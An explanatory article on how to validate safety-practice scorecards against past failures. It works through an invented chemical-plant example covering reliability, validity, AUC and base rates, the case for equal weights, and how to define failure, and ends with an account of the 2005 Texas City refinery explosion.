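# Validating Checklist Scorecards of Organisational Safety Practices Against Past Failures

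## What a safety scorecard is and what it means to validate one

A safety scorecard is a fixed list of practices that an organisation should follow, with a rule for scoring each one and a total score. Safety professionals have used such lists, usually called audits, since at least 1970. *Occupational Health and Safety Management Audit Instruments* (Bigelow and Robson, 2005) reviewed eleven of them for ordinary workplaces; in the oldest, a rater graded 29 activities from poor to excellent. Outside groups now score AI developers, the companies that build advanced general-purpose AI models, in much the same way. Readers tend to take a low total as a sign that the organisation is likely to fail. Validating a scorecard means testing whether that inference is justified.

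### An invented example

Suppose an inspector wants to score companies that run hazardous chemical plants. The scorecard has ten items, and each earns 1 point if the evidence shows that the practice is present and 0 if it does not:

1. Someone outside the project can stop it.
2. The head of safety reports to the board and not to the head of production.
3. A written hazard analysis exists for every process on site.
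4. Operating limits state in numbers when staff must shut the plant down.
5. Staff can report a concern without giving their name.
6. The company investigates near misses (events that almost caused harm) in writing.
7. An outside auditor visits at least once a year.
8. Staff rehearse the emergency plan every year.
9. Contractors get the same safety training as employees.
10. Any change to a process needs a second engineer's signature.

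Every item counts equally, so the total runs from 0 to 10. The outcome, the event the score is supposed to predict, is a fatal accident at the plant within two years of the scoring date. The inspector sets a cut-off at 6 and classes any company below it as high-risk.

To test the scorecard, the inspector scores twelve past cases from records that predate the two-year window. Six are failure cases, companies that went on to have a fatal accident. The other six are comparison cases, companies that ran similar plants over a similar period without a fatal accident. All the numbers are made up.

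| Failure case | Total | Comparison case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | G | 4 |
| B | 3 | H | 6 |
| C | 4 | I | 7 |
| D | 5 | J | 8 |
| E | 6 | K | 9 |
| F | 8 | L | 9 |

The failure cases mostly have lower totals, but the two groups overlap. Company F had eight of the ten practices in place and still had a fatal accident, while company G had four and got through the two years without one.

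### What a total can claim

Company G's total of 4 could support several claims, some much stronger than others. The weakest is that G had four of the ten practices in place, which documents, interviews and a second rater are enough to check.

A stronger claim is that G was worse run than K, which scored 9. This holds only if the ten items reflect the quality of safety management in general. The inspector could test that by comparing the totals with other signs of good management, such as staff surveys or the judgement of an engineer who has never seen the scorecard. This test doesn't require knowing which plants had accidents either.

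Readers usually care about the claim that companies scoring like G have fatal accidents more often than companies scoring like K. Only this claim needs outcome data. It could be false even if raters agree perfectly and experts approve of every item.

Evidence that an organisation has the listed safety practices does not establish that it is less likely to fail. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes that organisations can comply fully with their safety processes and still produce a catastrophe. If they are right, an organisation could earn an accurate score of 10 out of 10 and still have a disaster. But all three cases are failures, so they cannot show whether fully compliant organisations fail less often than others,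 which is the comparison a scorecard's validity depends on.

Safety scorecards can borrow a rule from psychology and education, where tests have been validated for much longer. Under *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association and other professional bodies, validity belongs to a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use, not to the test itself. Each interpretation therefore needs its own evidence. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) applies the same rule to AI systems. On this view, a claim that a scorecard is valid is incomplete unless it specifies how the scores will be interpreted and used.

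### Reliability and the kinds of validity

Reliability is the consistency of the scores. If two raters score company G separately and both give it a 4, that is evidence of inter-rater reliability. If one rater gives it a 4 in March and again in April, that is evidence of test-retest reliability.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, describes content validity as whether an evaluation covers the full scope of what it is supposed to measure or only the part that is easy to measure. The invented scorecard's content validity is doubtful because it has no item on maintenance, and badly maintained equipment can kill people in a chemical plant.

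A scorecard has construct validity if its total score measures the quality of safety management, which nobody can observe directly. The total should rise and fall with other measures of that quality and not merely reflect something else, such as company size. A large company could score well because it employs people to write the documents that raters look for.

Predictive validity is the one that concerns failure: do organisations with lower totals go on to fail more often? It is a form of criterion validity, which means agreement between a score and some outside standard. (The labels are not settled. Bigelow and Robson treat the correlation between audit scores and injury rates as construct validity, and note that others would call it criterion validity.)

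*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examines evaluations of properties such as situational awareness in AI systems. It covers construct and content validity but leaves out criterion validity, which requires comparison with an outside standard, on the ground that no established gold-standard measure of those properties exists. A scorecard can also be checked for construct and content validity before any failure has occurred, but those checks don't test whether it predicts failures.

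A score can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. One example, which Bigelow and Robson describe, is the American Industrial Hygiene Association's universal audit. Its developers reviewed 13 public standards and guidance documents and picked four that they thought covered the content of all 13. They split these into single clauses and reorganised them into 27 elements with 486 measurement criteria, which experts from labour, industry, academia and government then reviewed. Bigelow and Robson call the audit's content validity strong.

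Dyjack and colleagues then tested its reliability in 2003. Two auditors spent a day at each of four workplaces and scored 102 of the criteria from 0 ("absence") to 5 ("state of the art"). Both auditors had helped to design the instrument, held doctorates and had more than 15 years of experience, which should have favoured agreement. Their agreement ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 on weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers commonly look for 0.70 on coefficients of this kind. The auditors thought that the single day on site and the six-point scale might have lowered their agreement. Yes/no items could therefore do better, but two auditors and four sites are too few to tell.

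Poor reliability limits everything else a scorecard can do. If one rater gives company G a 4 and another gives it a 7, G's class depends on who rated it. Reliability alone guarantees very little, though. Raters will agree on how many pages a safety manual has, but few people would expect the page count to predict accidents.

### Sensitivity, specificity, AUC and base rate

With the cut-off at 6, the twelve invented cases fall out like this:

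| | Below 6 (high-risk) | 6 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Failure cases | 4 | 2 |
| Comparison cases | 1 | 5 |

Sensitivity is the share of failure cases that the cut-off flags, here 4 of 6, or 67%. Specificity is the share of comparison cases that it leaves unflagged, here 5 of 6, or 83%. The two trade off against each other. If the inspector raises the cut-off to 7, it also flags company E, which raises sensitivity to 83%, and company H, which lowers specificity to 67%.

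AUC, short for "area under the curve", describes the score without committing to a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure case scores worse than a randomly chosen comparison case, with ties counting half. Six failure cases and six comparison cases make 36 pairs. The failure case has the lower total in 28 of them, the two tie in 3, and the failure case has the higher total in 5. So

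AUC = (28 + 3 × 0.5) / 36 = 29.5 / 36 ≈ 0.82.

An uninformative score would get 0.5 on average, and one that separated the groups perfectly would get 1. With only twelve cases, luck could have contributed a good deal to the 0.82 result.

AUC measures only how well a score ranks cases. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, criticise the use of such figures as a stand-in for safety when judging AI models, because accidents arise from the whole system of people, incentives and machinery around the model. The paper is about model performance, but its caution also applies to scorecards of organisations, since Company F had a fatal accident despite being near the top of the invented ranking.

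None of these figures gives the probability that a flagged company will fail. For that the inspector needs the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs among all companies of the kind in question. In the twelve cases half the companies failed, but only because the inspector picked six of each. Suppose that in the whole industry 2% of companies have a fatal accident in any two-year window, and that the scorecard performs on 3,000 of them exactly as it did on the twelve:

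| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| No fatal accident | 490 | 2,450 | 2,940 |
| All | 530 | 2,470 | 3,000 |

Of the 530 flagged companies, 40 have a fatal accident, or about 7.5%, compared with 4 out of 5 flagged companies among the twelve past cases. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both tables, so the drop is due to the lower base rate. The scorecard is still informative, since a flagged company is roughly nine times as likely to have a fatal accident as an unflagged one, whose risk is about 0.8%. That might be enough for deciding which plants to inspect first, but it would be a poor reason to close one, because more than nine in ten flagged companies would not have had a fatal accident.

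### Testing on the past and testing on the future

The inspector in the example carried out a retrospective validation, in which the outcomes were already on record before anyone scored the cases. In a prospective validation, the inspector would fix the items, scoring rules and cut-off, score companies as they are today, and then wait for the outcomes.

Waiting for future accidents is the better test, but it is often impractical, and it relies on people dying to supply the data. If each company has a 2% chance of a fatal accident in any two years, an inspector who followed ten companies would expect one fatal accident per decade and would need about 60 years to collect six.

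A clean record is also weak evidence of safety in the meantime. A company with a 2% risk of a fatal accident over two years has a 98% chance of avoiding one, and a company with five times the risk still has a 90% chance. Bigelow and Robson, citing the process-safety literature, likewise note that the absence of accidents is not enough to show good safety performance where accidents are very unlikely to begin with.

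So people turn to past disasters, where the harm has already happened and the outcome is known. Kroll and colleagues argue that the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and *Challenger* were well known beforehand, though the disasters may look like freak events, and that social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting. If the warning signs were there before the accident, a scorecard applied to the earlier records has some chance of picking them up.

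The same paper repeats an aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". This is a fair account of where safety items come from, but it creates a problem for retrospective tests. If someone writes an item after reading an accident report and then tests the scorecard on that accident, a flag is little evidence that the scorecard works. A rater who knows the outcome may also read an ambiguous memo as proof that a practice was missing.

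Medicine has the same two-step problem. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* discusses a 2016 retrospective evaluation by Gulshan and colleagues, in which an AI system detected diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs with high sensitivity and specificity. According to the paper, this is evidence for that specific task, but any wider reliance on the system needs support from the setting where doctors would use it, including prospective evaluation.

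### Prediction and causation

A practice can be a sign of a careful organisation without preventing accidents. Suppose careful managers tend to set up anonymous reporting lines and to replace worn valves, but only the new valves prevent accidents. Item 5 would then predict fatal accidents quite well, but a careless company that set up a reporting line to gain the point would be as dangerous as before.

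Research on safety certificates shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, since replaced by ISO 45001. A workplace earned the certificate by having the required processes in place, so it was somewhat like a scorecard with a single pass mark. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified systems of this kind with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not, between 2010 and 2018. (The University of Southern Denmark's page *Prof. Peter Hasle* describes the source of such certification data as a Danish government database.) Two years before certification, the adopters already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents. Three years after certification, the gap was almost the same, at 15%.

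In these numbers, the certificate predicts safety, but there is no sign that earning it made workplaces safer. Safer workplaces may be more likely to apply. Dyreborg and colleagues say workplaces may also have improved while preparing for the certificate, in which case some of the early gap would be a real effect of the standard.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied the same standard in the United States with data from 1995 to 2016. They also found that workplaces seeking certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. After matching certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and comparing changes over time, however, they estimated that certification cut injury and illness cases by 20%. The studies counted different outcomes, but that does not obviously explain the disagreement, because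 the Danish study found no fall in all reportable accidents either. A Canadian comparison does not settle the question. According to the Institute for Work & Health's *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries*, firms in a certification programme called COR had serious-injury rates 12 to 17% below those of other firms, but the researcher said his design could not show whether the programme was the reason.

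How much this matters depends on who is using the score. A buyer who wants to avoid dangerous suppliers only needs the score to predict which ones are dangerous, and all of these studies support using a certificate that way. A regulator who wants to make item 5 compulsory needs evidence that reporting lines prevent accidents, and the inspector's twelve cases would not provide that evidence even if the scorecard had separated them perfectly.

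## Choosing the items and adding them with equal weights

The inspector in the invented example began with ten finished items, but a real inspector has to find the items first. They usually come from investigations of past accidents, published standards, and theories of why organisations fail.

### Items from accident investigations

The sociologist Barry Turner was one of the first to look for common features in disaster inquiries. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) examined the public inquiries into three major disasters and found the same problems: rigid institutional beliefs, "decoy" problems that distracted from a bigger one, neglect of outsiders' complaints, difficulty handling information, strangers on site who made the hazard worse, failure to follow regulations, and a tendency to play down emerging danger. He argued that these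 problems build up unnoticed during an "incubation period" until an event triggers the disaster. If he was right, someone with a good list could in principle find them before the disaster.

Some of these features are easy to turn into checklist items. For example, an inspector can check whether a plant logs and answers complaints from its neighbours. A decoy is much harder to score, because a rater can recognise one only if they know what the bigger problem was.

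Researchers at the University of Bristol later applied the approach across industries. *Organisational and Cultural Causes of Accidents* (McBride, Taylor and Marsh, 2011) reports that a study of ten major events found "strikingly similar" precursors whatever the industry. *A study of the precursors leading to 'organisational' accidents* (Taylor, van Wijk and colleagues, 2015) analysed twelve investigations and derived statements of what a well-run organisation should do. There were 150 of these "expectations" by the time of *Achieving greater resilience to major events* (Taylor, Carhart and colleagues, 2020), grouped under ten themes such as leadership, competence and the management of contractors. Most came straight from the investigators' findings, and the researchers strengthened a few on their own judgement.

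Kroll and colleagues carried out a similar exercise for people who build AI systems. They describe six organisational errors that recur in accounts of past disasters, and say that the list isn't exhaustive. The right-hand column below adds a made-up example of an item for a chemical plant.

| Recurring error | Disasters cited | Possible item |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | *Challenger*, Three Mile Island | Anyone on shift can look up which safety equipment is out of service |
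| Incentives that favour output | Boeing 737 MAX | A safety reviewer can veto a start-up |
| Permanent rush | Chernobyl, USS *Scorpion* | The head of safety signed off every inspection that managers postponed in the past two years |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | The board receives the full results of every failed safety test |
| Mistaking safe components for a safe system | Chernobyl | The hazard analysis covers interactions between units that are each working normally |
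| Pushing responsibility onto operators | Uber's self-driving car crash, Air France 447, Chernobyl | Staff have rehearsed, against the clock, every emergency step that depends on them |

Kroll and colleagues picked these disasters to illustrate the errors, so the table is a good source of candidate items but only weak evidence that any of them predicts failure.

### What failures alone cannot show

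In *Improving resilience to major safety events by analysing case studies*, Taylor, Carhart and colleagues plot their twelve events against the ten themes in a grid. Of the 120 cells, 103 mark a theme as a significant precursor and another 12 mark it as mentioned or strongly implied, which might suggest that all ten themes matter.

The remaining 5, all under contractor management, mean "not apparently applicable". The grid has no symbol for a theme that an organisation handled well. The researchers also chose the events partly for how far the investigators looked into organisational and cultural deficiencies, so a grid with few marks would have been surprising.

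A bigger problem is that all twelve organisations failed, as did those in Barkett and colleagues' three cases. For example, Taylor and colleagues found pressure from the business environment, such as a very tight schedule, in every event. If 90% of companies without a fatal accident were under the same pressure, then with the 2% base rate from the earlier example, learning that a company is under pressure would raise its estimated risk from 2% to 2.2%. If only 30% were, it would raise the estimate to 6.4%. The twelve investigations fit both possibilities equally well.

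Charles Perrow, the sociologist who developed the theory of "normal accidents", made this point about investigations in general. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on Turner's work, reproduces a passage in which Perrow calls investigations "left censored", meaning that they examine systems that failed and leave out systems with the same characteristics that did not. A list built this way also misses whatever keeps the surviving systems safe, because public inquiries are held only after something has gone wrong.

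Kroll and colleagues come closer to a comparison when they discuss SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for assuring the quality of work on submarine hulls. By their account, the only vessel under the programme that the Navy has lost in an accident is the USS *Scorpion*, whose planned overhaul the Navy had cut back to return it to service faster. This gives one failure to compare with many survivors, but to support an item on postponed maintenance, someone would need to find out how often the Navy cut back the overhauls of the submarines that survived.

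Investigators can also make a list look better than it is by using it in their work. Taylor and colleagues suggest in their 2020 report that investigators could use the expectations as a checklist. That might well improve investigations, but later reports would then mention the listed themes more often, even if the themes had become no more important.

### Items from standards and theory

Standards avoid some of these problems. Their clauses often state a requirement that a rater can check, and committees usually write them for a whole industry, not just for the plants that had accidents. The universal audit was based on such clauses. But if the law requires a practice, nearly every company may have it, in which case the item can't be used to tell companies apart.

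Some frameworks are too loose to score as written. Kroll and colleagues cite the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is deliberately not prescriptive and needs substantial interpretation before an organisation can use it. Two inspectors who interpreted it separately could easily produce different scorecards.

Theory can supply items for accidents that haven't happened yet and a reason to expect each item to matter. But theorists disagree, sometimes even about whether a practice raises or lowers risk. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and with little slack, however good the safety devices. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations", which perform safely despite unreliable components, put more faith in checks and overlapping responsibilities. Kroll and colleagues note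 that the two camps disagree about whether added controls help or just add complexity and therefore risk. So it might be right to either add or subtract a point for item 10 on the invented scorecard, the second engineer's signature.

An inspector can combine the sources by taking candidate items from accident reports, keeping those with a plausible mechanism and a clear direction, and borrowing wording from a standard where it is precise enough. Recording which accident suggested each item helps prevent anyone from later testing the item on that accident.

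### Making "strong safety culture" decidable

Raters would struggle to score "strong safety culture" as an item, even though Taylor and colleagues found shortfalls in safety culture in all twelve of their events. Reason (1997) remarks that, to people with an engineering background, many descriptions of organisational culture seem to have "the definitional precision of a cloud". He defines it as shared values and beliefs that interact with an organisation's structures to produce norms of behaviour, but a rater still couldn't tell from this definition which document to open.

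Kroll and colleagues have a different objection. Following the sociologist Silbey, they warn against treating culture as an instrument that managers can install like an operating system. They argue that culture affects which safety actions people see as legitimate but doesn't carry out those actions, and that adopting its elements one at a time doesn't reduce risk predictably. They cite experiments in which devil's advocates had limited effects when their dissent was not authentic. An item that gives a point for appointing an official critic could therefore reward a practice that has little effect.

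A rater can score behaviour that a good culture should make more likely. Taylor and colleagues' expectations on reporting suggest one such behaviour, which is giving feedback to people who report a problem. An inspector might turn this into the following item, with invented thresholds.

| Part of the rule | Wording |
|---|---|
| Item | In the 12 months before the scoring date, staff who raised a safety concern got a written reply within 30 days, stating the action taken or the reason for taking none |
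| Evidence | The rater draws 20 concerns at random from the dated log, or uses all of them if there are fewer, and gives 1 point if at least 90% have such a reply on file |
| Not enough | A policy that promises replies, or a manager's assurance that staff get them |
| Empty log | 0 points |
| Missing log | 0 if the company has the log and withholds it; "unknown" if the log is lost or the rater has no means of requesting it |

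The thresholds are arbitrary, but two raters who follow them should usually reach the same answer. An empty log scores 0 because, at a large plant, a year without any logged concerns is more likely to mean that staff didn't report them than that there were none. This could be unfair to a very small plant, so the inspector might apply the rule only above a minimum number of staff.

The new item is much narrower than "strong safety culture". A company could also satisfy it with form letters, the kind of symbolic compliance Kroll and colleagues describe. Requiring a stated action or reason makes that harder, and a rater could go further and check whether the company took the actions it listed.

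### When the evidence is missing

Missing evidence is a bigger problem when scoring past cases. After a fatal accident, investigators may publish enough for a rater to score all ten items, while a plant that never had an accident may have left usable records on only six.

If four of a comparison company's ten items are unknown and the inspector scores them as 0, the company can't get more than 6 even with all ten practices in place, and the scorecard looks worse than it is. Scoring unknowns as 1 has the opposite effect, because a company with none of the practices still gets 4 points. Leaving the unknown items out and rescaling the total assumes that undocumented practices resemble documented ones, which is doubtful if companies keep better records of the things they do well.

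A safer rule is to keep "unknown" as a separate code and report a range. A company with four practices present, three absent and three unknown has a total between 4 and 7. If the cut-off is 6, that company can't be classified with certainty. The inspector can still test the scorecard under the least favourable assumption by giving unknown items 1 point in failure cases and 0 in comparison cases. If the failure cases still score clearly lower, the missing records can't explain the difference.

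The checklist needs a separate code for "not applicable". If a plant has no contractors, giving it 0 for item 9, contractor training, would penalise it for a hazard it doesn't have. The inspector can instead score it on the other nine items and rescale the total, so that 6 out of 9 becomes 6.7 out of 10.

### The case for equal weights

Giving every item one point can look naive. Perrow criticised a blueprint for organisational learning because everything in it was "(equally) important". The obvious alternative is to use regression to find the weights that bring the total as close as possible to the recorded outcomes of past cases.

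In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that equal weights often do as well or better. He called a model "proper" if its weights are optimal for predicting the outcome, and "improper" if they come from elsewhere, such as intuition or a decision to make them all equal. He compared the approaches in five studies. The figures below are correlations with the true outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

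| Prediction task | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new cases | Best possible fit to the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of 111 Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
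| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported | 0.97 |

Equal weights predicted better than the average human judge every time. They also predicted new cases better than fitted weights did for the student grades and the faculty ratings, though the two rows on grades describe the same students and shouldn't count as separate successes. Fitted weights did clearly better for the psychiatric patients, where the researchers had 861 cases and 11 predictors. That is about 78 cases per predictor, compared with nine for the grades.

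Dawes says that it may take 15 or 20 cases per predictor before fitted weights do better than equal weights on new cases. A ten-item scorecard could therefore need 150 to 200 cases, and the inspector has twelve.

With so few cases, fitted weights partly reflect chance. Suppose that none of the ten items is related to accidents. A regression will still find weights that match the twelve outcomes quite well, because it can adjust ten weights to fit coincidences in the data, but those weights won't help predict new cases. On average, k unrelated items explain k/(n − 1) of the variation in n outcomes. For ten items, that is 10/11, or 91%, with twelve cases and 10/199, or 5%, with 200. Equal weights avoid this problem, provided that the inspector fixed the items and their directions before looking at the outcomes.

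Dawes argues that experts are still needed because people are good at choosing what to look at, though bad at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded a set of features and rated overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did. An inspector who trusts an auditor's observations might still have reason to distrust the auditor's overall impression.

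None of the five studies is about accidents. The closest example in the paper is a bankruptcy study, in which 43 loan officers tried to identify which 30 of 60 firms would fail within three years. They were right about 74% of the time on average, while the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly. So a single good item can predict better than experts who have several. It's less clear that this applies to safety, where there may be no item as informative as that ratio.

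In a blog post titled *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Andrew Gelman quotes more recent results by Andreas Graefe from nine models that forecast US elections between 1976 and 2012. Replacing the fitted weights with equal ones cut forecast error by 4% on average. An equal-weights model that pooled the variables from all nine had 29% less error than the most accurate original model. Which variables were included seems to have mattered more than how they were weighted.

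Gelman suggests a compromise he hadn't tried, which is to start from equal weights and adjust each one slightly to fit the data. With twelve cases, the weights would probably stay close to equal, but the method could be useful as cases accumulate.

### How much the weights change the total

Dawes says the choice of weights has a "flat maximum", because weights near the best ones give almost the same predictions. To see why, suppose there are k items, each standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has correlation r. One inspector adds the items with equal weights. Another gives item i the weight wᵢ, and these weights have mean m and variance v.

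Write A for 1 + (k − 1)r. This is the covariance of any one item with the equal total: 1 with itself, plus r with each of the k − 1 others. It follows that:

- the equal total has variance kA;
- the two totals have covariance kmA;
- the weighted total has variance k[m²A + (1 − r)v].

Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives

correlation = 1 / √(1 + (1 − r)v / (m²A)).

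If there are ten items and the second inspector weights five of them 1 and the other five 3, then m = 2 and v = 1. If the items correlate at r = 0.3, A is 3.7 and the totals correlate at 1/√(1 + 0.7/14.8), or about 0.98. If the items are uncorrelated, the totals correlate at 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. Tripling the weight of half the items therefore hardly changes the ranking if the items tend to occur together, and changes it moderately if they don't.

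The correlation describes the whole group of companies, and an individual company's standing can still change a lot when the weights change. Two companies with five practices each tie under equal points, but if one has the five heavily weighted practices and the other has the five lightly weighted ones, the second inspector gives them 15 and 5.

The formula also assumes standardised items. Dawes points out that adding unlike quantities, such as test scores and grade averages, makes no sense unless they are standardised first. The problem is milder with yes/no items. If five of ten items are each present in 50% of companies and the other five in 95%, the more common items vary less and so influence the ranking less. Applying the formula to the items' standard deviations gives a correlation between the raw and standardised totals of about 0.99 if the items correlate at r = 0.3, and 0.93 if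 they are uncorrelated. An inspector can reasonably score such items at one point each without standardising them.

### When equal weights fail

Equal weighting depends on the items pointing in the right direction. Suppose that ten uncorrelated items matter equally, but two of them actually increase risk. The equal-weight total then correlates at only 0.6 with the total that has the signs right. The number of near-miss reports might be scored in the wrong direction, since a high count could mean a dangerous plant or a plant where people report things. Designers can reduce this risk by writing down each item's expected direction and the reason for it before scoring, and by dropping or rewriting any item whose direction is in dispute. An item about how managers respond to reports is less likely to point the wrong way than one that counts them.

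Irrelevant items do less damage. If two of the ten are unrelated to the outcome and the rest matter equally, the scorecard's total still has a correlation of about 0.89 with the ideal total. But irrelevant items are easy to include because "safety" covers very different events. SHP Online, a trade publication, warns that the causes of personal injuries differ from the precursors of major accidents, and that most safety culture surveys focus on the former. Taylor and colleagues think that many of their findings on major events should also apply to everyday injuries, so the overlap may be considerable. The inspector should still require a plausible path from each item to the specific outcome, and use separate scorecards for outcomes with different causes.

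Near-duplicates are harder to spot. Suppose three of the ten items are versions of one practice, such as a reporting policy, a reporting form and a reporting officer, and companies always have all three or none. The list then covers eight practices but counts one of them three times. If the eight are unrelated, that one practice accounts for 9/16, or 56%, of the variance in the total. Long lists are especially likely to contain near-duplicates. Taylor and colleagues accept some overlap between their sets of diagnostic questions so that an organisation can use each set on its own, which is sensible for a review but would distort a sum.

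The example Dawes himself used to promote equal weighting has the same flaw. When the Denver police were choosing a new bullet, researchers gave equal weight to its stopping effectiveness, the chance of serious injury and the chance of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts' ratings of the two kinds of harm were almost perfectly correlated, so harm in effect counted twice. The city may have wanted this, but nobody had explicitly chosen it. An inspector can avoid this double counting by merging duplicates into one item, or by averaging them and counting the average as a single item.

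Adding points also lets strengths make up for weaknesses, which is wrong when one barrier is essential. For example, a plant running a reaction that can overheat and explode might have nine of the ten practices but no numerical limit for shutting down. It would score 9, although anonymous reporting and annual drills may be little help to an operator who doesn't know the reaction has become dangerous. Giving the limit more points helps only if its weight exceeds the weight of all the other practices combined.

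A must-pass item prevents a company from making up for a missing essential practice with points from other items. The inspector classes a company as high-risk if its total is below 6 or if it lacks the essential practice. Multiplying the ten yes/no scores instead of adding them would be much too strict, because it would make every item must-pass.

Must-pass items can catch more accidents but also add false alarms. In the earlier example of 3,000 companies, the cut-off flagged 530 companies, of which 40 had a fatal accident, and missed 20 others that had one. Suppose that half of those 20 lacked shutdown limits, as did 10% of the 2,450 unflagged companies without an accident. Making shutdown limits a must-pass item would catch 10 more companies that had an accident and add 245 false alarms. Sensitivity would rise from 67% to 83%, while the share of flagged companies that had an accident would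 fall from 7.5% to 6.4%.

Rater errors also matter more on must-pass items, because scores on other items can't offset them. With three must-pass items and a 5% chance of wrongly marking each one absent, a company that has all three practices would fail at least one 14% of the time. The inspector should therefore use few such items, choose them for a known physical or organisational reason before seeing any results, and have a second rater check every failure. If the evidence on a must-pass item is missing, the company should stay unclassified until someone finds it, unless its other items already put it below the cut-off.

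## Defining failure so that cases can be compared

The inspector's outcome so far is a fatal accident at the plant within two years of the scoring date. This leaves open whether to count a contractor who dies falling off a ladder, or someone who is burned within the two years but dies a month after they end. If two people could go through the same records and disagree about which companies failed, the outcome is as unreliable as a vague checklist item.

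### The parts of a definition

A usable definition of failure specifies the type of event, its minimum severity, the organisational unit it belongs to, the time window, the exposure, and who detects and reports it. Laws that make AI developers report incidents have to specify much the same things. Here is a full definition for the invented example.

| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| Type of event | An unplanned release of a hazardous substance, a fire, an explosion or a runaway reaction in the process equipment |
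| Severity | At least one person dies of their injuries within 12 months of the event |
| Unit | One plant and the company that operates it on the scoring date; deaths of contractors, visitors and neighbours count |
| Time window | The event begins within two years after the scoring date |
| Exposure | Hours of hazardous operation and number of start-ups; the inspector leaves out plants that ran for less than 18 of the 24 months |
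| Detection | Coroners' records, checked against the regulator's; the company's own reports can add a case but can't remove one |

From here on, "fatal accident" in the example has this meaning.

Defining failure by company can make a company look more dangerous just because it has more plants. If every plant has a 1% chance of a fatal accident during the study period, a company with one plant has a 1% chance of being a failure case, while a company with 20 plants has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰). Defining failure by plant avoids this.

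A longer window includes more events, but the practices that the rater scored may change before it ends. Rarer events need longer windows. In *Coal Mine Safety*, a study of US underground mines, Morantz (2013) analysed injuries by quarter but deaths by year, because most quarters had too few deaths to analyse.

### When "failure" covers too much

Different practices prevent different kinds of failure, so cases become hard to compare if an inspector who has too few fatal accidents to study adds other failures. A numerical shutdown limit can prevent a reactor explosion but does nothing to stop a manager from inventing sales. Having different people approve and make payments helps prevent fraud, and testing each batch helps prevent the sale of defective products. Product recalls are especially hard to use as failure cases, because a company that tests thoroughly may find more defects and so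 recall more products.

A few items, such as anonymous reporting, could plausibly help with all three types of failure. But most of the total score would be irrelevant to any given failure, and the test result would depend on the mix of cases. Suppose the scorecard has an AUC of 0.82 for explosions and 0.5, no better than chance, for frauds and recalls. If the comparison cases stay the same, the AUC for the pooled failures is the average of the three AUCs, weighted by the number of failures of each type. It is 0.61 if the three types are equally common and 0.76 if eight in ten failures are explosions.

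### The Texas City refinery

Injury rates can be a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, even though injuries and explosions both harm people at the plant and seem much more alike than explosions and frauds do. BP relied on injury rates to judge the safety of its refinery in Texas City, Texas, and failed to prevent an explosion there that killed 15 people in 2005.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports the federal investigation of an explosion on 23 March 2005. Operators restarted a distillation tower after a maintenance shutdown and pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours while the outlet valve was closed. The level indicator showed the level falling when it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm failed to go off. The 170-foot tower overflowed into a pipe, and the rising pressure opened relief valves, which sent the liquid to a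 drum whose stack was open to the air. Liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated into a flammable cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited.

The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured another 180. All 15 were contractors working in and around temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told BP's head of refining that their rate of recordable injuries was the "best ever". Six days before the explosion, the head of the site told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 might be the best ever too. BP's executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved. Other measures looked much worse:

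| Measure at Texas City | Before the explosion |
|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | "Best ever" in July 2004 |
| Losses of containment, such as leaks | Up from 399 a year in 2002 to 607 in 2004 |
| Closure rate for process-safety actions | Down from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004 |
| Actions from process-safety incident investigations | 33% closed at the end of 2004 |
| Share of time that equipment was available to run | 79th of 82 US refineries |

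Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 also found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and not enough about catastrophes. The site's safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that someone would probably be killed at the refinery in the next 12 to 18 months.

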